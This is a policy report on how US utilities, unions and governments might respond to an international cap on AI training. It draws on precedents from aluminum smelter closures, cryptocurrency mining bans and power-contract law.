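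Michigan voters approved a stricter ban on political contributions in November, passing Proposal 2 with 81 percent of the vote. It prohibits contributions from regulated utilities and from companies with more than $250,000 a year in state or local government contracts, according to WIRED's *Michiganders voted to get corporate money out of politics* (2026). Michigan already barred corporations from giving directly to candidates, so the main change is that the ban now covers executives, board members, lobbyists and their immediate families, as well as companies' political action committees, which collect donations and pass them on to candidates.

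The state's two largest utilities, DTE Energy and Consumers Energy, sued in federal court two days after the vote. They claim that the ban violates their freedom of speech and association, is too vaguely worded, and unfairly singles out utilities. One plaintiff is the 86-year-old mother of DTE's treasurer, who has no role at any utility but could no longer donate to candidates (La Nación's *DTE, Consumers sue to block ‘money out of politics’ proposal*). The restriction on family members may be the easiest part to challenge, although New Jersey, Connecticut and New Mexico have similar rules for relatives of government contractors. Courts have generally protected corporate political spending but have more readily accepted narrow limits aimed at corruption.

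Even if the ban survives, it will not apply until about the middle of 2028, because its provisions take effect 18 months after adoption, according to WXYZ's *Proposal 2 approved by Michigan voters. Here’s what happens next*. It also covers only candidates for state and local office, according to Apel's *Michigan voters approve ‘Money Out of Politics’ ballot initiative; lawsuit filed*. DTE's executives could still give to the members of Congress who would vote on a training cap, and DTE could still lobby them.

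More than 100 politicians, including Michigan's governor-elect, Jocelyn Benson, pledged not to take contributions from utilities, Meyer reports. Winning candidates for governor in Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin, Nevada and Maine promised to appoint commissioners who would put customers first.

### How companies win decisions after losing elections

Voters choose officials every few years, mostly for reasons unrelated to data centers, while utilities and developers deal with those officials all the time. A rate case can involve thousands of pages of testimony. The company has lawyers and engineers working on it full-time, while a household would save only a few dollars a month by winning.

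Companies can also ask for decisions that attract little attention. In late 2025, DTE asked Michigan's commission to quickly approve a 19-year contract for a data center in Saline Township without a public hearing, according to CBS News' *Michigan OKs landmark regulations that push up-front costs to data centers*. State law allows approval without a hearing if a contract will not raise other customers' costs. DTE said the data center would help keep rates down, but without a hearing, opponents would have had little chance to test that claim.

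Defenders of existing policy can preserve it by blocking a bill at any one stage of the legislative process. Georgia lawmakers from both parties began their 2026 session interested in moratoria and smaller tax breaks, then adjourned without passing limits on data centers. Governor Brian Kemp kept defending the industry even though nearly 53 percent of likely Republican primary voters, and more than 75 percent of Democratic ones, disapproved of a data center in their community. He was in his last months as governor, so he had little to lose politically. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How Brian Kemp became the champion of Georgia’s data center future* (2026) describes how the state's Chamber of Commerce has recruited local leaders to support new projects.

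Bills that raise companies' costs can also benefit them. A permitting bill that senators from both parties wrote in 2026 would make new data centers of 20 MW or more pay the full added cost of their power and wires. It would also speed up environmental reviews and cut the time limit for suing over a federal permit from up to six years to 150 days. A coalition of 185 environmental, labor and community groups called it a back-door deal for data centers.

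Developers won their clearest recent victory in Texas, two weeks after Hinojosa won. State regulators resumed issuing air permits for data centers in mid-November (CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says*). Abbott had told them to wait until the grid operator completed its review. His office then told them that the operator had finished gathering information on the effects on communities, although it had not published any findings. The operator was due to report on December 10, and the state's utility commission planned to discuss the results a week later (La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*).

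One of the first permits went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data center in Starbase, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Hinojosa doubts she can stop approved projects, so a permit issued before she takes office on January 19 could be worth far more than one still pending then. But the investment bank TD Cowen expects the permits to increase the pressure on her to take a firm stand, which would make an early compromise with developers less likely.

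## What happened to utilities that lost aluminum smelters

Utilities have hardly any experience of losing large AI customers, but several have lost aluminum smelters, which use electricity in much the same way. A smelter extracts metal from refined ore by running a strong electric current through it day and night. The smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, drew 482 MW, as much as a large data center campus, and averaged 98 percent of that, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission. Utilities built or kept whole power plants to supply such customers.

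Electricity matters far more to a smelter's owner than to a technology company. Hawesville's power cost $206 million a year, almost 40 percent of the cost of producing its aluminum. At Kentucky's other smelter, in Sebree, the share was almost 35 percent, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission (2014). Hawesville paid about $50 per megawatt-hour, so a price $10 lower would have saved it about $41 million a year. Smelter owners therefore have a strong reason to close a plant, or threaten to, when they can get cheaper power elsewhere.

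Smelters also employ many more people per unit of power they use. The job figures for the two Kentucky smelters come from the Associated Press (2014).

| Site | Permanent jobs | Power | Jobs per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawesville, Kentucky | 700 | 482 MW | 1.5 |
| Sebree, Kentucky | 500 | About 400 MW | 1.3 |
| Ormet, Ohio, at full operation | 1,000 | 540 MW | 1.9 |
| Meta's first campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana | About 500 promised | 2,262 MW of new plants | 0.2 |

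By this measure, a smelter supports six to eight times as many permanent jobs as Meta's campus.

### Kentucky: most of a utility's load in six months

Big Rivers Electric is a cooperative that supplies three local cooperatives in western Kentucky, which together serve about 112,000 customers. The Hawesville and Sebree aluminum smelters once accounted for about two-thirds of its load and revenue, according to WEKU's *PSC Approves Big Rivers Plan to Sell Power to Nine Ky Cities* (2016). Their contracts let them leave with one year's notice. Hawesville left in August 2013 and Sebree at the end of January 2014, when Century Aluminum owned both.

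Big Rivers asked the Kentucky Public Service Commission for a rate increase each time. The figures come from the commission's two orders, *Application of Big Rivers Electric Corporation for an Adjustment of Rates* (2013) and *Application of Big Rivers Electric Corporation for a General Adjustment in Rates* (2014).

| | Hawesville | Sebree |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Big Rivers' own load | About 40% | About 35% |
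| Share of revenue | About 35% | About 30% |
| Yearly increase sought | $74.5 million (21.4%) | $70.4 million (26.5%) |
| Yearly increase granted | $54.2 million (15.5%) | $36.2 million (14.1%) |
| Plant Big Rivers planned to idle | Coleman | Wilson |

The first increase added about $17 to the average monthly bill, according to WKYU's *Big Rivers Electric Rate Increases Approved* (2013). The second would add about $15 for households, but Big Rivers used reserve funds to postpone it until 2015, the Associated Press (2014) reported. Together the two orders raised wholesale rates by about 42 percent for homes, farms and small businesses, before reserve funds were applied, and by about 27 percent for large factories. The commission had assigned $18.3 million of the first increase to the Sebree smelter, which left three months later, so the remaining customers had to cover that amount too.

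Big Rivers got only about half of its second rate request, partly because the commission took $20.2 million a year of the Wilson plant's depreciation out of rates and let the utility ask for it later. The commission had already done the same with $6.2 million for the Coleman plant. Customers could still have to pay these deferred costs.

Kimberly-Clark, Domtar and Aleris, which ran factories in the area, argued that Big Rivers' creditors should bear 69 percent of the cost of the unneeded power plants because the creditors had known the smelters could leave. The state's attorney general opposed charging customers anything for the lost smelter demand, and the Sierra Club wanted Big Rivers to consider bankruptcy. The commission refused to make creditors pay because a cooperative has no outside shareholders to absorb losses and a default could have led to bankruptcy. The three companies gave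 notice of an appeal before the commission approved the first rate increase, according to WKYU's *Western Kentucky Industries Appeal Electric Rate Increase*.

An earlier rescue of the smelters had caused much of the problem. After a bankruptcy, Big Rivers had leased out its power plants in 1998, and the smelters' owners had agreed to rely increasingly on market power. In 2007 the owners said they could not stay in business at market prices. Big Rivers took its plants back in 2009 to supply the smelters at cost, and the commission approved because it feared an economic disaster in western Kentucky. Big Rivers also built a transmission line so that it could sell the power elsewhere if the smelters left. Then cheap shale gas pushed market prices below Big Rivers' costs, so the owners wanted market power again and Big Rivers could not easily sell its own power. The commission called the excess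 capacity "a direct result" of the effort to keep the smelters open.

Big Rivers helped negotiate agreements that let both smelters stay open by buying power on the market, through one of its member cooperatives, instead of from Big Rivers. The Coleman plant had to keep running for a while because the grid near Hawesville needed it. The regional grid operator was due to pay Big Rivers $41 million a year toward Coleman's fixed costs, $12.3 million more than the Kentucky Public Service Commission (2014) had assumed when it set rates. New power sales postponed the Wilson plant's shutdown until at least February 2015. In December 2016, almost three years after the Sebree smelter left, the commission let Big Rivers sell power to as many as nine Kentucky cities. Those sales would cover part of its fixed costs.

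### Ohio: paying a smelter to stay

Ormet, the largest customer of AEP Ohio's parent company, left AEP Ohio's territory in the 1990s, when electricity was cheap on the open market, and returned after prices rose. State regulators approved its return in 2006 with a discount worth at least $56 million over two years, according to the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio's *Application of Ormet Primary Aluminum Corporation for Approval of a Unique Arrangement*.

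In 2009 Ormet asked the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) to tie the price it paid AEP Ohio for electricity to the world price of aluminum. The plan PUCO approved used a target aluminum price for each year. If aluminum sold at or below the target, Ormet paid only what it could afford while covering its other costs. PUCO initially capped this discount at $60 million a year. If aluminum sold above the target, Ormet would pay 2 to 8 percent more than the normal electricity rate, depending on the year and the aluminum price. In return, Ormet had to keep 650 full-time workers.

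The price of aluminum never rose above the target. Ormet took the maximum discount every year, and by August 2013 the total had reached $218 million. AEP Ohio collected most of the lost revenue from its other customers, according to Justia's *In re Application of Ormet Primary Aluminum Corp* (2011). A $60 million discount for 650 jobs comes to about $92,000 per job, while the average wage at full operation was about $56,000. AEP Ohio had so many customers that a typical household paid only about $2 a month toward Ormet's discount, compared with about $32 a month for Big Rivers' two increases.

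In October 2012, Ohio's utility regulator let the aluminum producer Ormet postpone paying its electric bills, with AEP's agreement, Utility Dive reported. If Ormet never paid, AEP Ohio could charge its other customers up to $20 million. Ormet filed for bankruptcy four months later, then asked for a lower price, to get its discounts sooner, and for the right to buy power from other suppliers. It said the only alternative was liquidation.

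The steelworkers' union filed comments, and public officials and residents sent PUCO letters, many of them supporting Ormet. A consultant for the company predicted that the region would lose 3,117 jobs if the smelter closed, but did not count the harm higher electricity bills would do to other businesses. AEP Ohio wanted to recover the full cost of any discount. It also wanted Ormet to pay a $61 million exit fee if it switched suppliers, with $43 million of the fee going to AEP Ohio's other customers. Ohio's consumer advocate argued that closing the smelter would cost customers less than the new rescue.

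In October 2013, PUCO offered a compromise that capped the price of generation and fuel at $50 per megawatt-hour through 2014 and moved later discounts forward, which gave Ormet an extra $42 million in 2013 and 2014. But it would not let Ormet change suppliers. Ormet called the offer inadequate, saying its price had risen more than 53 percent since 2009 while wholesale power had become cheaper. It announced that it would shut down and cut about 1,600 jobs (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, 2013). The smelter employed only about 670 people by then, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Ohio Smelter Faces Shutdown without Utility Rate Relief*, so the larger number may include earlier layoffs or workers elsewhere. Later that month, Ormet said it could not make its required payments and asked PUCO to stop AEP Ohio from disconnecting it (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, 2013).

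The discounts probably kept the smelter open for several extra years, but customers had no way to get their money back when it closed. PUCO had also noticed that Ormet drew workers from West Virginia and Pennsylvania but had never asked either state for help.

### The Pacific Northwest: selling power instead of aluminum

The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells electricity from dams on the Columbia River and its tributaries, lost its smelter customers during a power shortage. The region's ten smelters could use about 3,000 MW, and Bonneville was their main supplier. In 2000 and 2001, drought and California's electricity crisis pushed wholesale prices to many times what Bonneville charged. Some smelter owners found they could earn more by shutting down and reselling their power than by making aluminum.

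Kaiser Aluminum made hundreds of millions of dollars by selling power instead of using it at its smelter near Spokane. Workers and local politicians objected that the company was profiting from cheap federal power while employees lost their jobs. Golden Northwest, which owned two other smelters, agreed to use some of its proceeds to keep paying idled workers.

Bonneville had promised its customers more power than its dams could produce, so it paid smelters to stay closed to reduce the amount of replacement power it had to buy at crisis prices. Its other customers still paid 46 percent more from October 2001, though Bonneville had warned that the increase could exceed 250 percent without such cuts in demand.

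Most of the smelters stayed closed or reopened only briefly. Owners and unions later pressed Bonneville for affordable power, and it agreed to pay some companies cash instead of supplying electricity. Public utilities sued because their customers would pay for it, and in 2008 a federal appeals court rejected parts of the arrangement. The region's last operating smelter, near Ferndale, Washington, stopped production in 2020.

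### Tiwai Point: a threat that kept working

Ormet's last threat to close failed, but Rio Tinto, the mining company that owns New Zealand's only smelter, at Tiwai Point, has used the same threat successfully several times. The smelter uses about an eighth of the country's electricity, and the Manapouri hydroelectric station was built mainly to supply it. In 2013, when Rio Tinto was considering closure, the government paid NZ$30 million and the main supplier, Meridian Energy, agreed to a cheaper contract. In July 2020 Rio Tinto announced that it would close the smelter the following year, but in January 2021 it agreed to keep it open until the end of 2024 in return for a lower electricity price. In 2024 it signed electricity contracts for another 20 years.

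Meridian had good reason to give way. New Zealand's transmission lines could not carry all the surplus power north to the larger cities, so closure would have left some of it unsold and reduced the price of the rest. The national grid company has since strengthened those lines, which weakens the smelter's bargaining position. Other customers might have gained from the lower market prices after a closure. New Zealand's electricity regulator worried about the effect on these customers and in 2022 restricted very large contracts that could raise their costs.

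A discount can still be a good deal for other customers if losing the smelter would cost them more. Big Rivers attributed $63 million of its first rate request to Hawesville's departure, which works out as:

$63 million ÷ 4.14 million megawatt-hours = about $15 per megawatt-hour

If a smaller discount would have kept the smelter as a customer, the utility's other customers would have been better off paying for it. But they can't easily tell how large a discount an owner needs, and the owner has an incentive to exaggerate. Ormet's bankruptcy made its threat to close believable, but it also meant that customers might pay for another rescue and lose the smelter anyway.

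### Why a training cap would be different

Smelter owners closed or changed suppliers because of the price of power or aluminum, so cheaper electricity could change their minds. A discount could not make a banned training run legal, but a data center operator might still ask for one, claiming that it needed cheaper power to convert the site to serving customers. That claim would be harder to believe than a smelter's, because electricity is a small part of a data center's costs.

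The minimum bills and exit fees in modern data center contracts should also protect utilities better than one year's notice protected Big Rivers. But a commission that thought a data center might close for good could come under pressure to reduce those payments, as Ormet asked PUCO to do with its minimum charge in 2013.

Kentucky's experience is a poor guide to how long a power plant would sit idle today. The Coleman and Wilson plants, each with roughly 440 MW of capacity, lost their largest customers when wholesale electricity was cheap. The PJM region is now short of capacity, so a plant of that size there would probably find buyers much faster, unless a cap idled many data centers at once and ended the shortage.

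Big Rivers' customers in Kentucky also bore an unusually large share of the loss because they owned the utility, whereas Entergy and Georgia Power have outside shareholders. Those two companies are much larger than Big Rivers, so losing one smelter-sized customer would add far less to each household's bill.

### Data centers on old smelter sites

Developers now want former smelter sites because the sites have large grid connections and plenty of industrial land. Century Aluminum's *Hawesville to be redeveloped into high tech campus* (2026) confirms that Century has sold its Hawesville smelter, idle since 2022, to the data center developer TeraWulf. TeraWulf plans a campus for AI and other high-performance computing, and Century will keep a minority stake. Metalnomist's *Century Hawesville Aluminum Smelter Sale Signals a Shift From Metal to Data* (2026) gives the price as $200 million, which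 is about $415,000 for each megawatt the smelter used to draw.

Alcoa, the largest American aluminum producer, has been trying to sell ten former smelter sites to take advantage of the same demand. In April 2026 it was close to selling Massena East, in upstate New York, to NYDIG, a Bitcoin mining company, according to Bloomberg's *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site* (2026). Google has bought the site of a closed smelter in The Dalles, Oregon, next to its existing data centers.

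These sales show that a good grid connection can keep its value after the first customer leaves. They also make the smelters less likely to return, as Metalnomist points out about Hawesville. Century, an aluminum company, now has a small financial interest in AI demand through its stake in the new campus. If a cap on AI training were agreed before TeraWulf finished building, the site could be left without a large power user for a second time.

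## What happened when governments banned cryptocurrency mining

Cryptocurrency mining provides a more direct test of a training cap than aluminum smelting does, because several governments have used the law to shut miners down or refuse them power.

Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, relies on miners instead of a bank to check payments. Their computers around the world compete to solve a puzzle by guessing, and the winner records a batch of payments and receives new bitcoins. A miner's income therefore depends on how many guesses its machines make, and its main running cost is electricity. The machines need little more than power, cooling and an internet connection, and they don't have to be near customers, so an owner can pack them into shipping containers and send them wherever electricity is cheap. But most of them can only mine, so an owner that loses its power supply has to move them,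 sell them or run them in secret.

### China's ban and where the machines went

The Chinese government shut down mining in June 2021. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, reports that the world's hashrate, the number of guesses all miners make each second, fell 38 percent that month. The country shares come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a University of Cambridge research group.

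| Share of world mining | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | About 0 | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |

China's ban clearly sped up a shift that had already begun, as China's share of mining was falling and American mining was growing quickly. Containers of Chinese machines reached the United States, Kazakhstan and Canada over the summer, according to DSHR's Blog's *The Great Mining Migration* (2021), and total mining worldwide had almost fully recovered by late December.

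Mining also returned to China itself. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) attributes this to small, scattered sites, some of which used electricity from outside the public grid. The recorded amounts give a rough idea of how much the ban achieved. In May 2021 Chinese miners produced 70.9 exahashes per second (an exahash is a billion billion guesses). In January 2022 they produced:

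21.1% × 188 = about 40 exahashes per second

Seven months after the ban, China had a little over half as much mining as before, while mining in the rest of the world had grown by about 64 percent. Power demand would not have changed by the same proportions, because newer machines make more guesses with the same electricity.

### How reliable the locations are

Most miners join pools, which combine many owners' machines and share the winnings. A few pools tell researchers at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance which countries their members' internet addresses are in, and the researchers assume that all other miners are spread across countries in the same proportions. The sample has covered 32 to 38 percent of the world's hashrate, mostly through pools that used to have their headquarters in China, according to the centre's *Methodology*.

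A miner can fake its location by sending its traffic through another country. In August 2021 the data showed Ireland and Germany each with more than 4 percent of world mining, though the researchers know of no significant mining in either. Rerouting usually has a drawback for miners because a slower connection reduces their income, but a ban gives them a stronger reason to hide.

China's recorded share jumped from zero in August to 22 percent in September, too fast for anyone to have built hidden sites on that scale. The researchers think that many Chinese miners never stopped, but posed as foreign until they felt safe using local addresses. If so, China's true share in August was well above zero, and some of the growth recorded abroad that summer was really in China. The 38 percent fall in world hashrate is much firmer evidence that the ban worked at first, because analysts estimate it from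 how quickly miners solve the puzzles, without needing to know where the miners are.

### How the hosts reacted

Chinese provinces that had welcomed miners enforced the ban. Inner Mongolia had announced in early 2021 that it would close its cryptocurrency mines, after missing national targets for saving energy. Sichuan, where miners bought surplus hydropower in the rainy season, ordered power companies in June to cut off 26 suspected mining projects within days. Provincial leaders owe their jobs to the national government and many power companies belong to the state, so their cooperation doesn't show that they had little to lose, and it is even weaker evidence of how Texas or Louisiana would respond to a federal order.

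Kazakhstan gained the most mining relative to its size, then ran short of electricity. Its government raised taxes on miners and cracked down on unregistered ones, and mining there fell about 9 percent between October 2021 and January 2022. American states competed for the business. Georgia, Texas and Kentucky had more than half of US mining by the end of 2021, and the Cambridge researchers think favorable state laws may be one reason, along with cheap power.

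### New York's two-year moratorium

New York's dispute centered on Greenidge Generation, which owns a former coal plant in the Finger Lakes tourist region. After converting the plant to gas, Greenidge's owners began testing mining machines there in late 2018. By early 2022, the plant was using about 44 MW to run 15,300 machines, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022). Environmental groups warned that miners could take over as many as 30 other old fossil fuel plants in the state.

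In June 2021 the state Senate passed a moratorium by 36 votes to 27, but the Assembly never voted on it. Anna Kelles, the Assembly sponsor, blamed the unions, "mostly IBEW," the electricians' union whose members had wired the site. *Dems in NYS Assembly allowed IBEW to veto cryptocurrency moratorium bill* (2021) reports that Assembly leaders told her to resolve the unions' opposition before going any further. She said the union had only 40 jobs at stake. Kelles was explaining her own defeat, so she may have exaggerated the union's part in it. Shares in the company about to merge with Greenidge rose sharply as the bill's chances faded.

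Kelles had concluded that the lack of a time limit helped kill the earlier bill, and the 2022 version had a two-year limit. The electricians opposed it again, this time with the state AFL-CIO, the main federation of unions. The health workers' union 1199SEIU supported it, as did the Sierra Club and other environmental groups. About a dozen cryptocurrency companies were running a $1.5 million lobbying campaign in the state capital, though it targeted rules for their whole industry. New York Focus (2022) reports that the head of Coinmint, a mining company, gave Governor Kathy Hochul $40,000 and that the electricians' political committee gave her campaign $20,000. Hochul waited more than five months, then signed the bill two weeks after winning the November election.

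By the time New York's mining ban became law in 2022, it covered very little. For two years the state would issue no new or renewed air permits to fossil fuel plants that supplied miners directly, according to Fortune's *New York bans new crypto mining power plants* (2022). Miners could still buy power from the grid, as Coinmint did at a former aluminum plant in Massena. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that supported the bill, acknowledged that it did not cover plants that had already applied for permits. That exempted Greenidge, which said it employed 50 people. The company faced a greater threat from the state's environmental regulator, which had refused to renew the plant's air permit in June 2022, although Greenidge kept mining while it appealed.

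The moratorium ended in November 2024. Lawmakers later proposed taxing miners to help pay for rebates on household electricity bills. An industry group complained that AI and other data centers use at least as much power "yet face no such penalty," according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers Push Crypto Mining Tax to Lower Energy Costs*. Hochul has since restricted permits for large AI data centers too.

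New York's law is weak evidence about whether a law can reduce computing, because it stopped no existing mine. It is better evidence about the influence of unions. The electricians' union appears to have defeated a bill because 40 jobs were at stake, but a year later it could not defeat a narrower bill with a time limit.

### British Columbia refuses new connections

British Columbia's government went further than New York's, with the support of BC Hydro, the state-owned utility that would have sold the power. In December 2022 the government suspended new mining connections to BC Hydro for 18 months. This halted 21 projects that had requested 1,403 MW, according to Government of British Columbia (2022). The suspension didn't apply to seven mines that were already running or six that were close to connecting, which totalled 273 MW. CKPG Today (2022) reported that the exempt mines included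 two sites that Iris Energy, an Australian company, ran near Prince George.

BC Hydro expected to have spare electricity until about 2031, so it could have sold some to miners. But all the mining requests would have used about 16 million megawatt-hours a year, enough for 1.5 million homes. BC Hydro worried that it would run short of power for electric cars and industry, and that everyone's rates would rise. Manitoba had stopped new mining connections a month earlier. Its state-owned utility, Manitoba Hydro (2022), repeated the province's warning that unchecked mining could require billions of dollars of new plants and lines, and refunded the deposits of customers it turned away.

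State-owned utilities have no private shareholders who would profit from building those plants and lines, so their readiness to give up mining customers is a poor guide to how Entergy or Georgia Power would react to losing data centers.

Conifex, a forestry company that also produces power, challenged the suspension in court. It wanted to build two 150 MW computing sites, which would have used about 2.5 million megawatt-hours a year, nearly half the output of the province's new Site C dam, according to The Energy Mag's *British Columbia Court Upholds Bitcoin Mining Power Limits* (2025). Conifex argued that a utility must serve all customers without undue discrimination and cannot refuse customers because of how they use electricity.

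The first judge replied that a utility may treat customers differently if their use of power affects its costs differently. Conifex's projects would have used more than twice as much electricity as any of BC Hydro's nine largest customer sites. The judge ruled for the government in February 2024, but thought a complete moratorium, rather than a pause, would need new legislation. Riley (2025) dismissed the company's appeal a year later in *Conifex Timber Inc. v. British Columbia (Lieutenant Governor in Council)*, and two other judges agreed.

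The legislature had by then given the cabinet explicit power over mining connections. The cabinet extended the suspension in June 2024 and made it permanent in October 2025. A month later, the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia's *Energy Statutes Amendment Act, 2025* (2025) gave the cabinet the same power over data processing, including AI. The act also lets the cabinet allow a utility to charge its other customers for revenue the utility expects to lose because of such limits. A government that wanted to keep utilities from opposing a training cap could offer them the same protection.

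British Columbia treats AI more generously than cryptocurrency mining but less generously than older industries. Over two years, AI projects will compete for up to 300 MW and other data centers for up to 100 MW, while natural gas, minerals and manufacturing face no limit. The Government of British Columbia's *New legislation powers economy with clean energy, North Coast Transmission Line* (2025) justifies the limits by arguing that data centers generally bring fewer jobs and less revenue for the power they use.

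### Closing a mine or turning one away

Governments have found it much easier to refuse a new mine than to close an existing one. New York and British Columbia both protected miners that were already running. In British Columbia, a large project was exempt from the suspension if it had reached the second of three stages in BC Hydro's connection process. One of Conifex's sites, planned to start at 3 MW, had reached that stage.

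Newfoundland and Labrador is an exception, because its regulator decided that the province's utility no longer had to guarantee electricity to a cryptocurrency mine that was already operating. A court upheld the decision. The order behind the regulator's decision still allowed the utility to sell surplus electricity to miners, but forecasts showed no surplus it could guarantee, according to Law360 Canada.

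A power supplier loses sales it already depends on when a government closes a running mine, whereas turning away a new customer loses it only possible income and saves it the cost of building for that customer. A limit on the size of future training runs would fall somewhere between the two, because existing data centers would stay connected but planned ones could become unnecessary. If governments phased in the limit, developers with signed connection agreements would probably ask for the exemption that miners received.

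### What would be different for AI

Some of the ways miners survived bans would not work for frontier training. A mining machine can earn money without being connected to others, so an owner can hide a few hundred in a warehouse. A large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, which makes them harder to scatter or conceal. Miners could also move abroad, and the United States took in more of the mining that left China than any other country. If the United States and China both enforced a cap, they would close off the largest destination. Countries outside the agreement would need a great deal of power to host training, and Kazakhstan struggled to supply even the miners it attracted.

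AI companies, however, have far more political influence than miners did. Amazon spent nearly three times as much on federal lobbying in a single quarter as cryptocurrency companies spent on their whole campaign in New York. British Columbia's energy minister could dismiss mining as a huge use of power that created "very few jobs," but hospitals, schools and businesses use AI. AI companies would also have less need to leave or hide, because they could still use their chips to serve customers if they were banned from training frontier models.

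### From mining to AI

Conifex gave up on mining in May 2024 and told BC Hydro it would use its two sites for AI instead. It insisted its connection requests did not need to change. BC Hydro replied that it might be impossible to restore the projects to their old places in the queue. The two sites would now take up the province's entire 300 MW allowance for AI.

Miners with working grid connections have had an easier time moving into AI computing. IREN, formerly Iris Energy, has been replacing mining machines in British Columbia with AI chips. In November 2025 it agreed to provide Microsoft with $9.7 billion of AI computing over five years from a Texas campus it had built for mining. TeraWulf, which bought the Hawesville smelter, also began as a Bitcoin miner. It has leased part of its mining site in upstate New York, a former coal plant, to an AI computing company.

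These owners had to install new chips, better cooling and usually backup power, but they already had land and a large grid connection. The power companies kept a customer that could now afford to pay more. If a cap emptied AI campuses, the power companies could not count on miners to replace them. Miners might take some of the power, but the Bitcoin network issues new coins at a fixed rate however many machines compete for them, so each campus that switched to mining would reduce what every miner earns.

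## How each interest would respond to a training cap

No American utility, power producer, construction union or governor appears to have taken a public position on an international cap on AI training. Their statements in 2026 deal with construction bans, electricity bills and competition with China. Any account of how they would respond is therefore an inference from those statements and from what each would lose.

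### What they have said about slowing the buildout

The closest thing to a debate over a cap began in March, when Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the data center moratorium. They presented it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). The industry's reply was mostly about the data centers themselves. Cy McNeill of the Data Center Coalition said a moratorium "would limit internet capacity, slow critical services" and eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). Much of that reply would not apply to a cap on training runs, which would leave data centers free to serve customers.

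After the November elections, the coalition's Dan Diorio warned that communities could miss out on tax revenue if the winners imposed the moratoriums they had promised (Associated Press, *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*). That objection would apply to a training cap only if the cap reduced construction.

Utilities have defended data centers as good customers. In late 2025, a spokesperson for the Edison Electric Institute told the Washington Examiner for *Price shock* that the institute's members had nearly 60 data centers and other large projects under way, which would need more than 27 GW. The spokesperson argued that such customers lower everyone's prices by sharing fixed costs. Drew Marsh, who runs Entergy and is the institute's vice chair, said at an energy conference that data centers would pay the full added cost of serving them and a share of the costs that existing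 customers already carry, according to T&D World's *EEI, Entergy Leaders Highlight Affordability, Grid Investment and Data Center Growth*. Both arguments apply whether or not a data center is used for training.

When politicians have proposed restrictions, utility executives have usually offered to negotiate. Allen Nye, who runs the Texas utility Oncor, told investors two days after the elections that his company supports fair cost allocation and protection for communities and water. He said it would be "working actively in legislation," according to T&D World's *Oncor Executives Prep for 20% Pop in Spending Plans* (2026).

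Others have invoked China. Liz Bowman, a vice president of the gas company Williams, said the country was in "a real race against China," as Broadband Breakfast's *Panelists Share Dueling Visions of Energy Grid in AI Race* (2026) reports. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, a Democrat from the state with the most data centers, said a moratorium "simply means China is going to move quicker," according to the Latin Times' *Democratic Sen. Takes Aim At Bill To Pause Building Of Data Centers* (2026). An agreement that bound China would answer this objection if inspectors could verify China's compliance. But Amodei concedes that a verifiable limit between the two countries may not be achievable, Hsiao reports, so opponents could argue instead that cheating would be hard to detect.

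Governors have moved furthest from their earlier positions, but their shift concerns data center construction and its costs, not a training cap. Pennsylvania's Josh Shapiro once welcomed data centers. In August he ordered new projects to get local approval and show how they would pay for their power, according to Scripps News' *Trump wants communities to embrace data centers, but opposition is growing* (2026). David Crowley, Wisconsin's governor-elect, opposed any moratorium until his Republican opponent pressed him to take a harder line, the Associated Press reports.

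### Whether a cap would excuse customers from paying

A data center company that could no longer train models might claim that the cap released it from its power contract. Two kinds of clause would matter. A **force majeure** clause suspends a party's duties when an event outside its control prevents it from performing them. A **change-in-law** clause settles who pays when a new law makes the contract more expensive or impossible to carry out.

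Since 2000 the Edison Electric Institute has published a standard contract for wholesale power, the Master Power Purchase and Sale Agreement. Its force majeure clause covers only events that prevent performance and that the parties did not anticipate when they made the deal. It expressly rules out claims based on the buyer's loss of markets or inability to use or resell the power economically. An AI developer that lost the right to train models but could still serve customers would struggle to qualify for relief under this clause. Long-term contracts such as Amazon's with Talen have their own wording, which could be more generous to the buyer.

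An American appeals court considered a similar claim in *Northern Indiana Public Service Co. v. Carbon County Coal Co.* (1986). The utility had agreed to buy 1.5 million tons of coal a year for 20 years. When cheaper electricity became available from other companies, the state commission told the utility to try to buy that instead, and it stopped taking the coal. Its force majeure clause covered government orders that prevented it from using the coal. The court ruled that the commission had not prevented this, because the utility could still burn the coal and had only lost the chance to pass the extra cost on to its customers. The utility had to pay $181 million.

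Under a training cap, a data center could probably still draw power and its developer could still pay for it, even if the most valuable use of that power had become illegal. An order to shut the building or disconnect it from the grid would stop the developer from taking electricity, but the developer might still owe money for lines the utility had already built.

Courts also occasionally release a party when an unexpected event destroys the whole purpose of a contract. In the English case *Krell v. Henry* (1903), a man who had rented rooms to watch a coronation procession did not have to pay the balance after the king's illness postponed the procession. A campus that could only train frontier models might qualify, but most campuses would not, since the same chips can serve customers.

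Regulated utilities' contracts look at least as hard to escape. Southern's chief executive, Chris Womack, described his company's minimum bills as "decoupled from electricity usage," according to Benzinga's *Southern Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Duke's chief executive, Harry Sideris, told investors that his company's agreements include minimum charges, termination penalties, credit support and advance payments, according to Benzinga's *Duke Energy Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Executives have reason to emphasize these protections to shareholders, and the wording of each agreement would decide any dispute. Where the minimum bill is part of an approved tariff, the utility generally can't waive it for one customer, so a developer would have to ask the commission for relief.

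A customer that signed a contract after governments announced negotiations on a cap would struggle to argue that the cap was unforeseen. The announcement would also weaken the utility's defense in a prudence review, so both sides would have reason to include an explicit change-in-law clause in any later contract.

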